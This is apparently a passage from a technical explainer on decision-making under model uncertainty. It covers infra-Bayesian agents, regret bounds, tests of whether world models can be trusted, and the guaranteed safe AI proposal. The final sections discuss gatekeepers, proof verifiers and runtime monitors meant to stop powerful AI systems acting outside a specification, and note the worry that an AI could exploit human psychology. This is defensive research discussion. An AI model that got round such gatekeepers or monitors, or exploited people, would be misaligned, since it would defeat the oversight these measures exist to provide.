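The bridge fails with probability 0.005 on dry days and 0.2 on rainy ones. The courier knows that a fifth of days are rainy and acts on the hypothesis that "on dry days the bridge fails at most 1% of the time." This hypothesis is true but incomplete, because it allows any failure probability in the rain. On a dry day, crossing is worth at least 10 − 110 × 0.01 = 8.9, so the courier crosses. On a rainy day, crossing could be worth as little as −100, so the courier takes the road, which is worth 5. This policy guarantees an average of at least 0.8 × 8.9 + 0.2 × 5 =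 8.12 a day and earns 8.56, compared with 5.16 for the courier who assumed a constant failure rate.

The courier can also use the same hypothesis to show that the policy stays within a limit on harm, without knowing the risk of crossing in the rain. If the failure risk must stay below 0.02 on any day, the policy is acceptable, because the risk is at most 0.01 on dry days and zero on the road.

An agent can also put ordinary probabilities on several partial hypotheses and average their lower expectations, weighted by those probabilities. It then assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. Suppose the courier gives probability w to the hypothesis that the bridge could do anything, even on dry days, and the rest to the 1% hypothesis. Crossing on a dry day is then worth 8.9 − 108.9w, which is better than the road if w is below about 3.6%. If every route has the same lower expectation under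 a hypothesis, that hypothesis doesn't affect the choice, whatever its probability.

### Updating without abandoning a good plan

An agent that uses a set of distributions needs a new update rule, because applying Bayes' rule to each distribution can make it abandon its own best plan. For example, a courier makes one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon, and can take a bridge or a road. The bridge fails with probability 0.08 at one of those times and never at the other, but the courier does not know which. Crossing the bridge both times guarantees 11.2, but a courier who replans after a safe morning crossing switches to the road and can guarantee only 6.6.

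The infra-Bayesian rule keeps track of what the plan would have earned if the morning had gone differently. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each member of the set as a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a probability distribution whose total may differ from 1, and b is a fixed amount of value. If L equals 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on the rest, and g is the payoff of a whole history, the update is

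(m, b) → (mL, b + m((1 − L)g))

The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. The second part adds the expected payoff from the histories that the observation ruled out. Rescaling the whole set at the end does not change how the options rank.

If the morning is the weak time, the chance of a safe morning crossing is 0.92. In the other 8% of cases, the courier loses 100, learns that the afternoon is safe and earns 10, which adds 0.08 × (−90) = −7.2 to b. If the afternoon is the weak time, the morning crossing is certain to be safe, so b stays at 0. (The formalism uses non-negative payoffs, but adding a constant to every payoff would not change the comparison.)

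| Afternoon choice | Value if the morning was weak | Value if the afternoon is weak | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.92 × 20 − 7.2 = 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Road | 0.92 × 15 − 7.2 = 6.6 | 15 | 6.6 |

The courier therefore crosses again, as planned. The morning's risk still matters after a safe crossing, because the guarantee of 11.2 depends on the afternoon crossing to make up for that risk if the morning was the weak time. The guarantee never applied to a courier who skips the second crossing whenever the first goes well.

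When the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the updated beliefs, unlike a Bayesian agent's, depend on the payoffs and on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

### Regret against a partial hypothesis

An agent that doesn't know which partial hypotheses are true needs a standard that does not require it to find the best policy for the real world. Appel and Kosoy compare its income with the best guarantee that a true hypothesis M offers. Over T rounds, its regret is

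T × (best lower expectation under M) − expected total reward

in the worst world consistent with M. Several hypotheses can be true at once, as in this list for the bridge:

| Bridge's failure probability | True? | Best policy | Guarantee per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 on any day | no | always cross | 8.90 |
| At most 0.006 on dry days | yes | cross only when dry | 8.47 |
| At most 0.01 on dry days | yes | cross only when dry | 8.12 |
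| At most 0.2 on any day | yes | always take the road | 5.00 |

An agent with low regret for every hypothesis on the list must earn nearly 8.47 a day in the long run, which is the highest of the true guarantees. A plain maximin planner that treated all four hypotheses as possible would always take the road.

Many learning algorithms assume the worst case that each hypothesis allows, then act on the hypothesis whose worst case is best. A courier using such an algorithm starts with the hypothesis in the first row and crosses in the rain. The true probability of two or more failures in ten rainy crossings is 62%, but under that hypothesis it is only 0.4%, so the courier will probably soon reject it. Those ten crossings lose 170 on average compared with the road, or 0.17 a day over 1,000 days, but they also break the limit on harm. A low-regret learner can therefore be unsafe while it learns,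 even if the policy it ends up with is safe.

### Regret bounds for imprecise bandits

The first detailed regret bounds are for bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses an option, or arm, and only what the agent has learned carries over to the next round. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives each arm an unknown set of outcome distributions.

In one example, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small city. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. An ordinary bandit algorithm assumes each setting of the lights has a fixed distribution of results, which is false here. Algorithms for adversarial bandits drop that assumption, but they need either a limited number of settings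 or a regular relationship between settings and rewards. The partial hypothesis specifies the expected total and leaves the split unspecified.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, finds the one that guarantees the highest reward, and plays that hypothesis's best arm. It repeats the arm until the average outcome allows it to narrow the set substantially, then chooses again. Its regret over N rounds grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors, so playing a hundred times as many rounds reduces the average regret about tenfold. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, which can be infinite.

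The theorem has four main assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an arm.
- The restrictions are linear equations.
- The reward changes smoothly with the outcome and is convex in it.
- A limited number of parameters describes all the hypotheses, in a linear way.

The bound gets worse with more parameters. It also gets worse when the allowed averages barely touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in a hypothesis can then change its guarantee a lot. Kosoy also proves that regret grows only logarithmically if there is a gap between hypotheses. Roughly, this means that whenever a hypothesis would lead the agent to a worse arm, its predictions for that arm differ from the truth by at least a fixed amount, so the agent can detect the error.

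The requirement for equations excludes the courier's hypothesis, because "at most 1%" is an inequality. Kosoy warns that simple problems with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. In one family of problems with arms in D dimensions, which comes close to using inequalities, regret over N rounds must grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 11, this rate is N^0.8. Over a million rounds, N^0.8 is about 63,000, while √N is 1,000.

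The courier avoids this difficulty because there are only four rules to choose from, one for each combination of routes in dry and rainy weather. An ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm can learn which rule does best, and the best rule must earn at least as much as any true hypothesis guarantees. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm's regret over T days is about 110 × √(4T), since the payoffs span 110. That averages 7 a day over 1,000 days, which is more than the road earns, and 0.7 a day over 100,000 days. For small problems like this one, partial hypotheses are therefore more useful for choosing a policy from existing knowledge than for learning faster.

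### From bandits to decisions over several steps

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any repeated decision with observations. A decision can be a policy for an episode of several steps, as long as the world resets between episodes. Their upper bound on regret combines the difficulty of prediction with a measure of how much reward the agent may have to give up while it can't tell two hypotheses apart from its observations. If this measure shrinks fast enough as the observations become more informative, and good predictions are possible, the agent can learn. If it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows as T raised to a power below 1.

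One method for finite sets of hypotheses and observations makes predictions with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits, on average, if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast contradicts it. The market sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep profiting forever, so the forecasts must come to agree with every true hypothesis. If forecast errors are measured by a standard distance between distributions, then with four hypotheses and 99% confidence, the sum of the squared errors is at most ln 800, or about 6.7, over any number of rounds.

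However, a forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. If the bridge fails 0.9% of the time on dry days, a forecast of 0.1% is consistent with "at most 1%" but makes crossing look safer than it is. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the market's reward forecast is too high.

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, under a limit on the total reward per episode. Over T episodes the regret is at most of order √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithms. The earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes, while √T is 1,000. Most work on learning in such processes requires an accurate simulator, but here the agent learns from the real world. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm has regret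 of order √T.

### Which robust bandits a computer can solve

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for one class of bandits. In this class, the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that stays clear of the ball's edge. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds, T, and regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. Their first version had a regret bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to the current one.

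The learner scores each arm by its worst reward over all outcomes, after adding to each outcome's reward λ times a measure of how unlike past data that outcome is. An unfamiliar bad outcome therefore counts for less, so the learner is willing to try arms it knows little about. It plays the best-scoring arm until the average outcome is unfamiliar enough to be informative, then updates and chooses again. Over T rounds, there are only about log T of these blocks. Each block adds about λ to the regret and each round adds about 1/λ, for a total of roughly λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T balances the two terms.

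Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Another is letting the arms fill a general polytope, a shape with flat sides. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

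### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the corners of each set of distributions, because the worst case always occurs at a corner and updating never adds corners. At each step, the agent compares a finite list of policies by their lower expectations, acts on the best one and updates. With a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

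The next test had two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of the reward. Its expected reward is at most 0.3 per step below the better arm's, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always picks the first. This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents, because the ones in the comparison were each certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

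They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing 1. A predictor puts 10 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested. But it had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test shows that it can plan when the world responds to its policy, without showing whether it can learn how the world responds.

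The most informative test included a possible trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which arm had which probability. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always takes the arm with the highest expected value. Regret here is how much less reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy if it knew which world it was in. This standard is stricter than a partial hypothesis's guarantee.

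| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior. Compared with a Bayesian with the right prior, it did no better in risky worlds and worse when nearly all worlds were safe. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm in a risky world added 9.6 to regret on average, while each pull of the worse arm in a safe world added 0.4. An agent that knew which arm gave more reward in safe worlds should therefore avoid that arm if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian would pull the trapped arm only if it were very confident that the world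 was safe, so the experiment supports caution mainly when nobody can justify that confidence.

The implementation handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. It can't yet plan the courier's two trips, where the second decision depends on the first. Its regret still grows in proportion to time, unlike the regret in the theorems.

### Objections and replies

Critics argue that reasoning about the worst case makes an agent too cautious. Proponents reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses don't describe, and that it can learn more informative hypotheses. They also argue that only worst-case reasoning gives a guarantee, because an agent that assumed the best about everything unknown could get far less reward than it expected.

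The reply works only if the agent has informative hypotheses to learn. Suppose the bridge turned out to be as reliable in the rain as on dry days, with a failure probability of 0.005. Always crossing would earn 9.45 a day. A courier whose only hypothesis is about dry days would still take the road in the rain and earn 8.56. That is more than the guaranteed 8.12, so the courier's regret would be negative, and by this standard nothing would seem wrong. Adding the hypothesis "at most 1% on any day" would raise the standard to 8.9 and give the courier a reason to try the bridge in the rain.

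As in robust planning, the guarantee fails if the true distribution lies outside the set. But a learner that also has the weaker hypothesis "at most 0.2 on any day" can then fall back on the road's 5. Proponents accept that some hypothesis must be true, but they consider this a much weaker assumption than realizability because the hypothesis only has to capture one useful regularity.

However, a partial hypothesis doesn't make up for a variable that the model leaves out. If rainy days come at random, a courier who ignores the weather can believe that the risk of crossing is at most 4.4% on any day without ever seeing evidence against it, and will keep crossing in the rain. To do better, the courier has to distinguish dry days from rainy ones, but doesn't need to know the risk in the rain.

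The regret bounds apply to problems that restart after every round or episode, so a bad trial does only limited harm. They don't apply if one failed crossing could end the courier's business. Proponents treat such traps as a separate problem from incomplete hypotheses, and an agent that faces both needs to limit its exploration as well as use a partial hypothesis.

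## Testing whether an agent's world model can be trusted

Every protection against model error depends on some assumption about the world. A partial hypothesis, for example, protects an agent only if it is true. An agent can't check all its own assumptions, so someone else often has to decide which uses of its world model to allow. This judge, who might be an engineer approving a new controller or a regulator licensing a vehicle, has the agent, its model and some data to work with.

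### Why a failure does not reveal its cause

When an agent does badly, its developers have to choose between improving its world model and improving the rule that turns the model's predictions into actions. Zhu and colleagues divide the agent's loss between the two. The decision rule's share is the loss that would remain if the same rule used a perfect model, and the model's share is the rest. The model's share can be negative, because a wrong prediction sometimes leads a poor rule to choose a good action. Zhu and colleagues prove that developers cannot determine the two shares by watching the agent.

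Suppose a courier can take a hill track, a bridge or a road, and the model predicts that all three earn nothing. The courier compares only the track and the bridge, and takes the track because they tie. The track does earn nothing, but the road earns 5 a day, so the courier misses out on 5 a day. If the bridge also earns 5, the courier would have taken it with a perfect model, so the whole loss comes from the model's errors. If the bridge earns nothing, the courier would have taken the track even with a perfect model, and the whole loss comes from leaving the road out of the comparison.

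In both cases, an observer sees a courier who takes the track every day and earns nothing. Watching for longer or knowing the courier's exact model and decision rule doesn't help the observer tell the cases apart. The bridge could also earn any amount in between, so the model's share could be anything from 0 to 5. Any estimate of that share must be wrong by at least 2.5 on average in one of the two extreme cases, and no method has a smaller worst-case average error than always answering 2.5.

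The model in this example is accurate about the track, the only route the courier uses, so checking its past predictions would reveal no fault. To find the cause, someone has to try the bridge. Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of small simulated worlds that differed only in the result of an action the agent never took. From the agent's record alone, they identified the cause 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With enough trials of the untried action, they identified it every time.

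Even a very accurate model can cause a large loss if the decision rule is badly designed. Suppose a rule picks the best of three options unless the model predicts a positive reward for the first, in which case it picks a worthless one. If the first option is really worth 0 and the model predicts 0.001, the agent loses the best option's entire reward. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that a judge assess the next proposed use of the model instead of assigning blame for the last failure.

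### Accepting a change only if the gain exceeds the error

Their method, Dual-Frontier, compares a proposed policy with the one already in use. The model may overrate the new policy and underrate the old one, so

true gain ≥ predicted gain − error for the new policy − error for the old policy

The judge accepts the change only if the right-hand side is positive.

Suppose the agent acts for ten steps, the model knows the rewards exactly, each reward is between 0 and 1, and the transition error is at most 0.01 in total variation distance. By the simulation lemma, the model's estimate of either policy's value could be off by up to 0.01 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 0.45, since the first transition affects nine rewards, the second affects eight, and so on. Because both estimates could be wrong, a switch needs a predicted gain of more than 0.9 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, the same transition error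 would raise that threshold to 99 out of a possible 100, so the judge would accept almost no switches.

A judge who knows how the errors affect the decision can use a much smaller bound. Suppose the courier now takes the road but wants to switch to the bridge, which has failed once in 100 crossings. The predicted gain is 3.9 a day. Given the data, the failure probability could be as high as 0.047, which is 0.037 above the estimate, so the model could overrate the bridge by 0.037 × 110 = 4.1. This exceeds the predicted gain, so the judge refuses the switch. After two failures in 200 crossings, the upper limit is 0.031 and the possible error is 2.3, so the judge accepts.

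The first request is refused because the evidence is too weak, which doesn't show that the bridge is worse. More crossings could settle the question. Dual-Frontier therefore sorts proposals into those good enough to accept and those that look promising but need more testing. The data needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin takes about four times as much.

One set of tests can serve many decisions. If the judge tests every transition and finds a set of models that contains the truth with 95% probability, that probability applies to all later comparisons, including those chosen after seeing the data. In a small simulated world, 664 trials were enough for 200 comparisons, while testing each comparison separately to the same standard would have taken 350,400 trials in total. The results are valid only as long as the world doesn't change.

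Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on 11,520 proposed changes in worlds with 16 states and four actions. Accepting every change with a positive predicted gain did harm in 5.1% of cases, and requiring the gain to exceed the estimated error cut this to 0.3%. With little data, the strictest version of the rule sometimes accepted no changes.

The test compares a change only with the current policy, and only on expected reward. If the courier already breaks a limit on harm, a change can pass the test and still leave the courier breaking that limit.

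### Tool-use results and calibration data

Zhu and colleagues then applied the rule to language models that call software tools. The agent, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote a function call. A second language model, serving as the world model, proposed a revision and predicted whether it would do better. Each rule in the comparison decided only whether to accept the revision. Success averaged 63% over three benchmarks when the agent worked alone, 51% when it accepted every revision, and 92% with Dual-Frontier. The table adds the results for one benchmark, BFCL.

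| Rule | Revisions accepted on BFCL | Success on BFCL | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | none | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Accept every revision | 100% | 22.5% | 50.8% |
| Accept if the world model is confident | 99.5% | 35.1% | 68.7% |
| Dual-Frontier | 55.6% | 78.1% | 91.6% |

These figures can't all be right. All the rules had the same revisions to choose from, so the second and third rows differ on only 0.5% of requests, yet their success rates differ by 12.6 percentage points. The last row is also inconsistent. Dual-Frontier kept the agent's own answer on 44.4% of requests, and the revisions were correct on 22.5%, so its success rate could be at most 66.9%. That is less than the reported 78.1% and less than the agent achieved alone. Unless Zhu and colleagues can explain the discrepancy, the tool-use results are weak evidence for the rule, though the argument behind it doesn't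 depend on them.

The rule also needs data with known answers, because nobody can calculate a language model's error from a formula. Zhu and colleagues set aside 20% of each benchmark's requests and used the correct answers to measure how far the predicted gains were from the real ones. They then chose an error bound large enough to cover most of these differences. With 100 requests set aside and a 5% error rate, for example, the bound would come from the 96th smallest difference, after an adjustment for how reliable each prediction looked.

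This calibration assumes that new requests are statistically like the old ones. In Mittal and Gupta's robot-arm experiment, a similar bound failed badly when the mix of actions changed. The 5% limit also applies to all requests, not just the accepted ones, so if a rule accepts one revision in ten, half of the accepted revisions could be harmful without exceeding the limit. A judge who cares about the accepted revisions should measure the harm among them directly.

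### CURE and video world models

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, apply a similar test to world models that generate video. Their planner generates a video of what each possible action would do, scores the outcome, and favours the actions that score best. Their method, CURE, checks whether the training data support these choices. It compares the planner with the simple policy of always taking some fixed action b:

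certificate = predicted gain over b − ε × support gap

Here ε is the model's typical error in comparing actions, estimated on held-out videos. The support gap compares the planner with the policy of always taking b. For each policy, an action's ratio is how often the policy takes it divided by how often it appears in the data. The gap is the root mean square, over the data, of the difference between the two policies' ratios. It is large if either policy relies on actions that are rare in the data. The model passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every b.

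Suppose the courier's model puts the bridge's failure probability at 0.01 when it is really 0.02. The model then overestimates the bridge's value by 1.1 and predicts a gain of 3.9 over the road. If half the recorded trips were by bridge, ε is 0.55 and the support gap is 2. The certificate is 3.9 − 1.1 = 2.8, which equals the bridge's true advantage. If only 1% of trips were by bridge, the support gap is about 10 and the certificate is −1.6. The model is just as accurate as before, but it fails unless the judge sets a very generous tolerance.

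Kim and colleagues tested CURE on a simulated ball, a simulated robot arm, and a task of pushing blocks on a table, the last both in simulation and on real robot video. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. In the simulated block task, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When they instead selected the same share of decisions by a standard measure of image quality, the selected decisions did worse than the rest, with a regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26.

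The certificate succeeds partly because it separates good models from bad ones. Its rank correlation with regret was −0.67 over all decisions but −0.40 among decisions made with a single model. Image quality had almost no correlation with regret within a single model (−0.03). The certificate also worked with CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video model. Regret there was 0.016 for decisions that passed and 0.245 for the rest.

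A failed certificate can also show what to fix. In the simulated block task, when only 0.5% of the training videos departed from a default action, average regret was 0.73. Adding 300 videos of the missing actions cut it to 0.29, compared with 0.38 for 300 more from the original source. Choosing new videos where the model was most uncertain also gave 0.38, perhaps because the model's uncertainty was low for some actions that were rare in its training videos. Comparing more actions with the existing model didn't help, as regret was 0.75 with 16 actions and 0.77 with 128.

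If the data contain some examples of the rare actions, CURE can also give those examples more weight in training or run more simulations. The table shows average regret over four tasks. The pessimistic planner uses ten models and ranks actions by a cautious estimate of their value.

| Training videos that depart from the default action | Standard model | Pessimistic planner | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
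| 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

In the first row, CURE and the pessimistic planner both had the 300 new videos. Those videos alone cut the standard model's regret from 0.69 to 0.44, so most of the improvement came from better data. The certificate helped there mainly by showing which data to collect.

CURE's planner chooses one action for the whole video, so the results don't cover agents that replan as they go. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the past choices and their outcomes. If earlier couriers crossed the bridge only on calm days and didn't record the weather, the certificate could allow crossing in high wind too.

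### Failures that accurate predictions would not prevent

Even if a world model's predictions are good enough, other parts of the system still need checking. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163 works to trace how an error can become an unsafe decision. It divides the process into six stages: the agent collects data and observations, estimates the current state, predicts what would happen, evaluates plans, acts, and learns from the result. Each failure is assigned to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety goes wrong.

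Several of these failures can happen even if the model correctly predicts the result of every action:

| Stage | Failure | Example for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A measurement is out of date | The wind reading is an hour old |
| State | The agent forgets or confuses something | The courier forgets that a plank is loose |
| Evaluation | The objective leaves out a harm | The payoff ignores people under the bridge |
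| Action | The agent acts too late or differently from the plan | The courier sets out after the wind has risen |
| Feedback | The record describes the wrong action | The log lists a planned crossing that never happened |

A harm left out of an agent's payoffs is especially hard to find by testing its predictions. Suppose the courier knows that the bridge fails with probability 0.03. By the courier's payoffs, crossing is worth 6.7, which is 1.7 more than taking the road. But each failure also injures people on the path below, a harm as bad as losing another 400. Including that harm makes crossing worth −5.3. Dual-Frontier and CURE would both still approve the bridge, because the model makes no errors and the predicted gain is positive.

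Wang and colleagues distinguish leaving a cost out of the objective from underestimating a cost that the objective includes. Underestimating a cost can be a prediction error. They cite studies in which an agent learned to keep a stated safety cost low in simulation. These results are evidence about that cost, but they don't show that it covers every harm that matters.

Safety systems can also corrupt the data that later models learn from. Suppose a warden sends the courier to the road on windy days, but the log still records a planned crossing and a safe delivery. The log would show no bridge failures in any weather, and a model trained on it would estimate the risk of a windy crossing as zero when it is 0.10. The log could be used to predict what happens while the warden is there, but not to decide whether the warden is needed. Direct evidence for this problem is limited. The study Wang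 and colleagues cite shows that such labels matter when training a policy in simulation, but it did not test a deployed world model.

An accident report rarely shows which stage failed first. To find out, investigators need records of what the agent observed and believed, which alternatives it considered, what it chose and what it did. With these records, they can tell a late command from a bad plan. They still can't learn what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so the problem that Zhu and colleagues identified remains.

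Wang and colleagues also separate evidence about predictions, plans, behaviour and long-term operation, because a good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. An agent may avoid collisions throughout a test even though its model omits a hazard that the test never included. A safety filter can also prevent accidents while hiding a defect in the model. A judge should therefore approve a particular version of the system for stated conditions, and test again when either changes.

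### Guaranteed safe AI

Tests cover only some of the situations an agent may face. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of methods that would require a mathematical guarantee before a powerful AI system could act. The approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
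- A verifier checks evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose that in the world model, the bridge has at most a 0.015 probability of failing on any day, and the specification allows a daily failure risk of 0.02. The verifier can prove that crossing once a day is acceptable. If a flood then raises the actual failure probability to 0.10, the proof is still valid because it is about the model, but the courier now faces five times the allowed risk.

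Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's supporters, accepts this limit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but argues that the model can be a *sound overapproximation* rather than an exact description. Such a model allows a range of possibilities that includes whatever the world actually does. For example, a model that only specifies that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature. Any plan that is safe under every possibility such a model allows is also safe in the world.

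The range must be wide enough to contain the truth but narrow enough that some useful plan passes, as with any uncertainty set. Critics doubt that anyone can achieve both in complicated settings. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a prominent critic, replied to Ammann that the approach suits well-understood, closed domains, while its supporters justify it by the dangers of much more general AI. He called the idea of useful sound overapproximations "risible" and the programme "vaporware". Another commenter asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. None of the replies on that page contains such a model, and the commenter's question seems to be the strongest objection for systems that talk to people.

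Steve Omohundro, who co-authored the 2024 proposal, replied that engineers can often avoid modelling the hardest parts of the world. They can put a *gatekeeper* between the AI and the equipment it controls. The AI may use any method to find a solution, but it must also supply a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper only has to check the proof. For a machine that makes DNA, the specification could be a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The gatekeeper then doesn't need to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do to people.

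The reply works for equipment with a limited range of permitted actions, but the board then has to make the judgement about biology. The guarantee is only as good as the board's list and the physical security of the machine. A list is also less useful when people want the AI to produce something new, because nobody has approved it yet.

Ammann also proposes checking observations against the world model while the system runs, and switching to a trusted backup if they don't match. Hatfield-Dodds supports this monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. Monitoring makes sense because the guarantee depends on the model, but the objection shows why the word "guaranteed" can mislead. A commenter who works on the approach similarly called the approach one imperfect layer of protection among several, and said that "guarantee" suggests something stronger.

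Monitoring may also detect an error too late. If the bridge's failure probability rises to 0.10, about two of the next 20 crossings will fail. At the promised rate of 0.015, two or more failures would happen only about 4% of the time, so they would be good evidence that the model is wrong. But by then the courier would have lost 200. A monitor that measured the river's height could stop the courier before the first failure, but only if the designers had thought of floods.

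### The state of the proposal in 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". The largest test of the idea described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by ARIA, a British government research agency. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees and to build support for gatekeepers.

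ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has changed its plans considerably. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so paying a separate team to develop the necessary AI skills no longer seemed worthwhile. The programme cancelled that work and turned to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between infrastructure systems.

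In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that the change moved £18 million into tools. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the plan focuses instead on making society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first, and possible later uses include energy, transport and medical devices.

Software is a sensible place to start because people have already verified real software systems. An earlier American programme used verified components, including the core of an operating system, in vehicles such as a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. Verifiers can also use the rules of a programming language to model software much more precisely than anyone can model a city or a person. Success with a firewall would therefore show that AI can reduce the work needed to produce proofs, but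 it would be little evidence that anyone can build a sound model of those harder settings.

As proofs become easier to produce, people also have more assumptions to check. According to the 2026 plan, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as verification expands. The plan funds tools that help people find missing cases and hidden assumptions, and research on who should decide which risks are acceptable. It suggests that verifiers may have to check some scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, for consistency instead of correctness. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
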